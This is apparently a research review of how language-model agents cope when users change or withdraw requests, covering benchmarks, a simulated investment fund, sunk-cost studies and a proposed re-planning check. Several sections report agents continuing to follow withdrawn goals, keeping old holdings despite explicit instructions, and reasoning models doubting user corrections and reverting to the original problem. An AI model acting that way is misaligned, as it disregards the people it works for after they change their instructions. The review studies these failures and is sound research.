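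Zhang and colleagues designed their IntentFlux test so that following a withdrawn request changes an agent's grade, but a wrong final answer can also come from an ordinary mistake.

### Reminders, reasoning and training

The simplest remedy Tack and colleagues tried was to add a sentence after each message telling the model to list every condition that still applied before answering. They also tried restating the whole current request each time. Both helped GPT 5.5 on the database tasks. With two switches, restating the request raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with no switches. The model therefore has some trouble acting on the current request even when it doesn't have to work out what that request is. The restatement was always correct because the program simulating the user had the correct request. A real agent would have to write its own restatement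 and could get it wrong.

More reasoning before each answer barely changed GPT 5.1's accuracy. With six changes, it went from 83% to 82% in mathematics and from 64% to 66% on databases. Training was more promising. Tack and colleagues used mathematics conversations with changing requests to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy on changing requests rose from 64% to 76% in fewer than 50 training steps, and it did no worse on fixed requests.

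### Changes that arrive while the model is thinking

A user may also send a correction before the model has answered. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers altered mathematics and programming problems, stopped a model partway through working on the altered version, and inserted a correction that restored the original problem. The main tests used three fairly small models that anyone can download, because companies' own services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning.

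Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. When it came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors after the correction involved what Wu and colleagues call *self-doubt*, in which the model's reasoning casts doubt on the correction and returns to its original line. In one programming problem, the user corrects a range of scores from "0 to *y*" to "1 to *y*." The model's output quotes the correction, notes that it contradicts the original problem, and keeps switching between the two.

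Wu and colleagues then added a short passage after the correction, in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the easier mathematics problems but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming.

The experiment compares continuing with restarting only indirectly. A model that discards its working and restarts with the corrected problem should do about as well as one that was never interrupted, so the accuracy lost by continuing is roughly the gap between interrupted and uninterrupted runs. But continuing usually takes less computation. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B never used more than 110% of the reasoning it used without an interruption, even when the correction came late. Restarting 90% of the way through would have taken about 190%. Its accuracy also stayed about the same wherever the correction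 came, so continuing worked well for this model. Qwen3-8B did much worse with corrections to programming problems, and restarting might have been worth the extra computation.

### Newer models

Three papers from October 2026 include more recent models. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 software tasks in which the user only adds or clarifies requirements. Average success was higher when the models received the requirements in stages (51.6%) than when they received a full specification at once (40.3%). GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 68.9% with staged requests and 59.0% with the full specification.

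This looks like the opposite of what Tack and colleagues found, but the tests differ. The requirements in the software tasks never contradict earlier ones, so the agent has nothing to discard. Each new request also gives it another full coding session, so the staged agents had more chances to get things right. The result therefore doesn't suggest that changing one's mind helps. Adding features also damaged finished work. When users also reported faults, 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed a later check.

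In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved a coding agent's work partway through a task and continued from that point twice, once with the task changed and once with it unchanged. All 17 agents tested did worse when the task changed. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 62% to 18%.

However, only ten of the 120 scenarios revise the goal. Most of the others are disruptions, such as a colleague editing the same code or a tool starting to work differently. The grading is also stricter after a change. For example, the agent must check the current state of the project before its next edit. The fall in scores is therefore partly due to these extra rules, not just worse code.

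Huang and colleagues include some cases that require undoing earlier work. In one, someone cancelled the task after it had affected something outside the project. GPT-5.6 Sol read the cancellation, compensated for the effect and confirmed that this had worked. It then stopped without touching the code, and the final check found unwanted edits still in the files. An agent that cancelled the Lyon room but left the caterer's order in place would make a similar mistake.

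*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 181 web tasks. Each change to the user's request arrives when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing its first list of flights, so that fast and slow agents receive it at a similar point in the task. Some changes are conditional. For example, a user who asked for a daytime flight might accept an overnight one if the daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent has to check the prices to find out whether an overnight flight is acceptable.

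DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met every requirement in 43% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 37% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 28%. On average, the five models met between 60% and 74% of the individual requirements. They responded appropriately straight after a change about two-thirds of the time.

The ranking is less reliable than the overall findings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models ranked, helped write the tasks and graded the results, which could have favoured its own work. An agent that finishes before it receives a change fails the requirements in that change. This may have lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's position, since it took the fewest steps.

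### Did the agents repair or replan?

None of these success rates answers that question, since an agent can reach the right answer either way.

Zou and colleagues looked for signs of reuse by counting actions. Most agents that succeeded did so within about ten actions after the message. But Opus 4.5 averaged only 11 actions in uninterrupted runs of the addition tasks, so ten actions are nearly enough to redo the whole task. Zou and colleagues also point to tasks that an agent completed both with and without the message, where the message added few or no actions. These tasks are weak evidence of reuse, since the agent could get the right answer without adapting.

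They also varied the timing of the message. Opus 4.5 did better when it came 80% of the way through (57%) than at 20% (47%), possibly because the model reused its earlier work. Smaller models seemed to do worse with late messages, but the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four positions, so at least one set is probably a copying error. In the coding test by Huang and colleagues, late changes were harder even for the strongest agents. GPT-6 Astra scored 20 percentage points lower for changes at the last three of the nine positions than at the first three.

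Experiments that control what the agent keeps give better evidence. On DynaRev's web tasks, discarding progress by resetting the browser after a change made results worse, while rewriting the instruction and leaving the browser as it was improved both quality and efficiency. In StreamBench, the simulated bookings test, restarting produced work about as good as rolling back.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, tested the effect of keeping an agent's finished work separately from the effect of keeping its conversation record. In 120 runs with GPT-5, the agent succeeded 11% of the time after a restart and did no better when it kept both its finished work and the full conversation. It succeeded 52% of the time when it kept the work but the conversation was replaced with a summary of what was done and what remained. Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect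 in the same direction. They told five coding agents about the change, then also let them check the current state, and finally removed the earlier conversation. The last step produced the largest gain for four of the five agents, though none scored above 18% even with all three kinds of help.

Chowdhury also tested how well models decide which results to keep. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then by rating, and the user now wants to be near the airport. The rating requirement hasn't changed, but the hotels that passed the rating filter are in the wrong place. A model that considers only the rating step will wrongly keep that step's result.

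In 188 artificial cases of this kind, GPT-4o judged the results one at a time. It achieved only 28% of the possible saving over a restart and kept 30 outdated results. Chowdhury then asked it just once what had changed and used an ordinary program to trace the consequences through the plan. This method achieved the whole saving and kept no outdated results. The program does much the same job as the causal links in older planners and needs the same kind of records. The method also relies on the assumption that discarding a result undoes it, which is true of a list of hotels but not of a booking.

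## When does saved work keep the agent on the old goal?

An agent that keeps its finished work may also keep pursuing the old goal. Zhang and colleagues call this *intent drift*, meaning that requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence what the agent does.

Saved work can keep the agent on the old goal in four ways. The agent may rely on a conclusion, such as a start time chosen to suit the Lyon train, that it drew from a requirement since withdrawn. It may leave an old setting in place, as in the InterruptBench case where the wrong starting point stayed in the map's form. Text from the earlier conversation may influence what the model writes next. Or the agent may stick with earlier work because of the effort already spent on it, as people often do. These causes need different remedies. For example, after the conversation is deleted, the agent must still clear the web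 form and separately correct any start time copied into an agenda.

### Planting requirements that the user withdraws

The IntentFlux test, by Zhang and colleagues, starts with a task that has a known grading method and splits the request into separate requirements. It then adds two kinds of outdated information. A *variant* is a value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A *decoy* is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws.

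The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade. Suppose a task asks for a list of customers, and the decoy limits it to customers with an email address. If every customer has one, the list is the same either way, so the test couldn't detect a model that obeyed the decoy.

The main test has 125 tasks covering programming, mathematics, database queries, function calls, table descriptions and summaries. At the easy, medium and hard levels, the simulated user introduces up to one, three or five variants per requirement, and up to the same number of decoys. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating the request. The table shows the percentage of tasks that earned full marks.

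| Model | Final request alone | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

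Every model did much worse when it had to work out the request from a changing dialogue. The drop is larger than it looks because full marks are nearly impossible on the table descriptions and summaries, which make up a third of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full marks on a description or summary, even when given only the final request. The realistic maximum is therefore about 66%, and the models came close to it when the request didn't change.

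The hard level has more changes of mind than most users would make. Its dialogues averaged 37 turns in a larger set of tasks built the same way. But the eight models lost between 19 and 30 percentage points even at the easy level, where dialogues averaged 13 turns.

Long conversations can confuse a model even if the request never changes. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as those in which the request changed. With partial credit, the model averaged 0.778 with the request alone, 0.734 in the long conversations without changes and 0.469 in those with changes, so length explains only about a seventh of the loss. In mathematics, however, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.67 in both kinds of long conversation, so the changes did no extra harm.

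The test gives good evidence that changes to a request cause errors, but weaker evidence that models keep following withdrawn requirements. The researchers read failed runs in which the user had withdrawn something and found that the final answer often left out the withdrawn item. In function calls, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong field, which means the model incorporated the change but did so incorrectly.

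Some of these failures may happen because the agent keeps conclusions after the requirement behind them no longer applies, but nobody has counted how many. The closest measurement is Chowdhury's test, in which GPT-4o kept some results that depended on a changed requirement. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, a tool that removes a requirement along with the conclusions drawn from it. They didn't test the tool with only that feature switched off, so the feature's contribution is unknown.

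### What an exact restatement leaves unrepaired

StateForge uses a second model, the *tracker*, to keep a list of the requirements currently in force. The tracker updates the list after each message, and the list is inserted just before the user's latest message, with all the earlier dialogue left in place. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B at medium difficulty. They also tested a version that replaced the tracker's list with the exact final requirements.

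| What the model received | Average score | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The final task alone | 0.778 | |
| The changing dialogue | 0.367 | 0% |
| The dialogue and the tracker's list | 0.467 | 24% |
| The dialogue and the exact final requirements | 0.549 | 44% |

The changing dialogue lowered the score by 0.411. When the model had a perfect list of what the user wanted, 0.229 of that loss remained, so better tracking alone would recover less than half of it.

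The old dialogue is the most likely cause of the remaining loss, since it still contains all the withdrawn values and the model's replies to them. Length may also contribute, as it accounted for a loss of 0.044 in the earlier comparison, or about a fifth of what remained. Another possible cause is that the list is less clear than the original request, since a check could recover the intended final request in only 95% of tasks.

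The exact share is uncertain because scores varied between runs. StateForge scored 0.467 in this comparison but 0.428 in a rerun, and Qwen3.5-122B averaged only 0.240 on medium dialogues in another of the paper's tables. When Tack and colleagues tried an exact restatement with GPT 5.5 on database tasks after two switches, a smaller share of the loss remained.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues gave a different result. Qwen3.5-122B worked on 100 tasks with simulated delivery, shop and travel services. It averaged 0.697 with the request alone and 0.594 after a dialogue in which the request changed. Adding the exact requirements to that dialogue raised the average to 0.764, so the old text did no visible harm once the model had them. A restatement from the user at the end of the conversation also helped, raising the average from 0.594 to 0.720. This is encouraging for agents that book and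 buy things, but the test covered only one model, and the changes had lowered only partial marks, since the model fully completed 19% of tasks with or without them.

### Starting with a clean context

A model's *context* is the text it receives each time it produces a reply. After a goal change, an agent can start a clean context that gives the model the current request without the old conversation. If the request were exact, this would be the same as giving the model the final task alone, which scored 0.778 in the written tasks.

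A real agent has to write the new request itself. With the dialogue still in place, the tracker's mistakes lowered the score by 0.082, from 0.549 to 0.467. The drop could be larger in a clean context, because the model couldn't look back and find a requirement that the tracker had missed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the tracker's list without the dialogue, but they did find that the quality of the list matters a great deal. The score was 0.156 with a very small model as the tracker, compared with 0.428 for the full-sized one in the same rerun.

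The tracker, StateForge, may not be necessary. It scored 0.428, while two versions of asking a model to recap the conversation scored 0.441 and 0.403 with the same number of model calls and the same token budget. Neither recap's score differed reliably from StateForge's in statistical tests, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the tracker, and a recap is simpler. The rerun didn't include a version with neither a tracker nor a recap, so it can't show exactly how much the recap improved the score.

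Ordinary summaries of the conversation helped little. A system that kept a rolling summary scored 0.354 and one that compressed the history scored 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the untouched dialogue. An effective recap has to make clear whether "in Lyon" or "in Marseille" applies, but an ordinary summary can preserve both without doing so.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how hiding a model's earlier replies affects its final answer. The researchers replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter context didn't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the researchers repeated it to match the length of the original reply.

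The harm was concentrated in a few replies. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with a complete request, and neutralized the model's replies one at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result, but most edits changed nothing. Some of the improvements may be luck, since several edits were tried in each conversation. The users in this study revealed their requests gradually and never withdrew anything, so the replies may have contained premature guesses, but they weren't written for a goal that was later abandoned.

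*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found that, in real conversations, replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave answers as good as the full history did, with about an eighth of the text. This may not hold for goal changes, because over a third of the users' messages made sense on their own, while a message such as "Make it Marseille instead" depends on what came before it.

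An agent with a partly completed plan can't forget everything, because it needs to know about the deposit and the tickets. It can start the new context with two lists, one of the current requirements and one of what now exists in the world. A similar arrangement worked best for GPT-5 in Chowdhury's experiment. Restarting also did better on cancelled requirements in StreamBench, which is consistent with this approach.

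### Holdings that the agent never sells

Clearing the agent's context does not undo purchases and settings left over from the old goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this in a simulated investment fund. The agent first bought shares to make a profit. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to switch to minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and its instructions explicitly told it to sell its high-emission shares.

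The researchers measured *goal drift*, or departure from the assigned goal, in two ways. Drift through action means that the agent buys the wrong shares or leaves money uninvested after the switch. Drift through inaction means that it fails to sell the old ones. The score for inaction is

share of the portfolio in high-emission companies at the end − the same share in a run that pursued low emissions from the start,

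or zero if the result is negative. If 30% of the portfolio is still in high-emission companies and the comparison run has 5%, the score is 0.25.

Agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Almost all the shares Claude 3.5 Haiku bought after the switch were the right ones, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old shares it kept. Measuring only new purchases would have missed this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled the switch almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially even when the phase before the switch was short.

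These are 2024 models, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in newer ones. GPT-4o mini ran the fund until ten steps after the goal changed, then another model took over the account and its history. Most of the newer models identified the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares. After a long first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently moved the whole portfolio to the new goal within ten steps.

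The same researchers ran an emergency-room simulation in which the agent had to prioritize patients. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think the simpler decisions may explain the difference. It may also matter that patients leave the queue once a doctor sees them, whereas shares stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them.

In most of these experiments, the original instructions announced the change of goal in advance, and the agent had to notice when it applied. In an experiment closer to a user changing their mind, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in a model's standing instructions after 15 steps, without sending a message about it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and in most runs so did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons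 before answering. Designers should therefore announce a new goal in the conversation as well as editing the instructions.

Arike and colleagues also investigated why drift grows with the length of the first phase. When they replaced that phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's past actions with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. This suggests models tend to continue their earlier pattern of behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

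### Reluctance to waste effort

An agent may also keep an old plan because its designer has penalised changes, and a large enough penalty can outweigh a new instruction. People sometimes persist without any such penalty. In the *sunk-cost fallacy*, they continue with something because they have already spent money or effort on it, even though no decision can recover what they spent. Researchers have looked for this fallacy in language models, with mixed results.

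Several studies found little or no sunk-cost effect in language models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) asked gpt-oss-120B whether to continue failing projects, with and without mentioning earlier investment. Mentioning it made no difference in nine of 12 conditions and less than two percentage points' difference in the others, compared with about 35 points for people. But the scenarios made the answer easy, because they described the prospects as poor and stopping as more cost-effective. Bose also reports that Pagliaro found weak or negligible effects in eight other models.

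*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on five scenarios. All seven leaned away from a failing commitment, the opposite of the usual human pattern, but five scenarios are too few to establish this. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found a slight sunk-cost effect in a model called Jev. All 2,000 of its responses were against investing, but the probability it gave to investing was five to nine percentage points higher when money had already been spent.

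How strongly a model sticks with an earlier choice can depend on the setting. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), o4-mini first put $10 million into one division of a company. If the division then did badly, the model gave it an average of only $4.7 million of the next $20 million. It gave $5.2 million when a predecessor had made the first choice, so being responsible for that choice didn't make it invest more. But when two copies of the model decided together as equals, they backed the failing division 99.2% of the time. That rate fell to 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised.

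In another of their experiments, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, and it gave that division 69% of the money. The role included stock options tied to the division, which were a reason to favour it apart from past spending. All these results come from one 2025 model.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game designed to measure how long people stick with a goal they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, but other models ranged from one extreme to the other, so a finding about one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

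The most useful experiment separates reluctance to waste effort from the influence of old text. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a question and a record of ten earlier searches, which either followed a dead end or covered unrelated documents in about the same amount of text. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the unrelated searches. The switching rate was four to 17 percentage points lower for seven of them, and for Qwen3-Next it fell from 87% to 23.5%.

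Xiao and Yu then described identical searches either as the model's own work or as a previous assistant's notes. The description made no detectable difference for any of the ten models. If models disliked wasting their own effort, work described as their own should have held them back more. The content of the record seems to matter instead, which is another argument for a clean context. The experiment used short, fictional documents, and the researchers wrote the searches into the record, so the models hadn't done the work themselves.

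Agents often persist too long. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined coding agents that tried and failed to recover from a serious error, and found that 82% of the failed attempts continued without making progress. The agents may have been reluctant to give up, or they may not have noticed the failure, since both would produce the same behavior.

### A check for leftover requirements

An agent or a human reviewer can check for all four problems without knowing which one is present:

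1. List every condition of the new goal, as when sorting the completed steps. Separately, list what now exists: bookings, files, messages already sent and settings, with any prices and deadlines.
2. For each result, setting, note or remaining step that the agent intends to keep, name the condition of the new goal that would fail without it. "The user asked for it earlier" and "it's already paid for" don't count.
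3. Give the two lists to a model in a clean context and ask for a plan. Leave out the old plan and the old conversation.
4. Compare the plans. For each difference, either change the agent's plan or name the cost or commitment that justifies keeping it.

The second instruction only finds things the agent should drop, while the separate plan can also find options that the agent never considered because of the old goal. The separate plan also guards against weak justifications, since a language model can usually produce a reason for keeping almost anything. Judging items one at a time led GPT-4o to keep outdated results in Chowdhury's test, so the reviewer should also ask what each item was based on.

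None of these studies tested the whole check. The evidence for it is that models did better without an old dialogue, and that leaving old holdings in place led to failures.

### Checking the workshop plan

Suppose the agent made its Marseille plan by editing the Lyon one. It kept its files and tickets, along with a few settings it chose while searching for a venue in Lyon.

| Kept item | Reason under the new goal | What to do |
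|---|---|---|
| 10:30 start | None, unless the invitations announced it | Check the trains to Marseille |
| Venue search limited to the area near the station | None, because it was based on prices in Lyon | Remove the limit |
| Lyon delivery address saved on a catering site | None | Replace it |

The start time shows why the agent needs to know the reason for a decision as well as the decision itself. If the invitations gave 10:30 as the start time, the agent should try to keep it for the guests' sake. It then has to find a train that arrives in time, which it might not have checked for if it had just copied the time from the old agenda.

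The separate plan might use the all-in-one Marseille hotel, which the edited plan left out because it kept the Lyon plan's individual steps for lunch, the projector and the badges. The separate plan might also move the workshop to a cheaper day, which would show that the first list should have included the promise to the guests.

The check takes time and computation. New plans took little of either in the study of disrupted trips by Yuan and colleagues, but a planner that has to search for venues again will need much more time. Someone also has to compare the two plans. Some differences will mean nothing, because a language model can produce different plans from the same request. If the same model writes both plans, they may also share a mistake. The agent may also throw away something useful because nobody recorded why it was there.

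The check is easier to justify before a large payment than before a small change. For the workshop, the agent should run it before paying for a room in Marseille, but it shouldn't delay the email telling guests that the event is no longer in Lyon.
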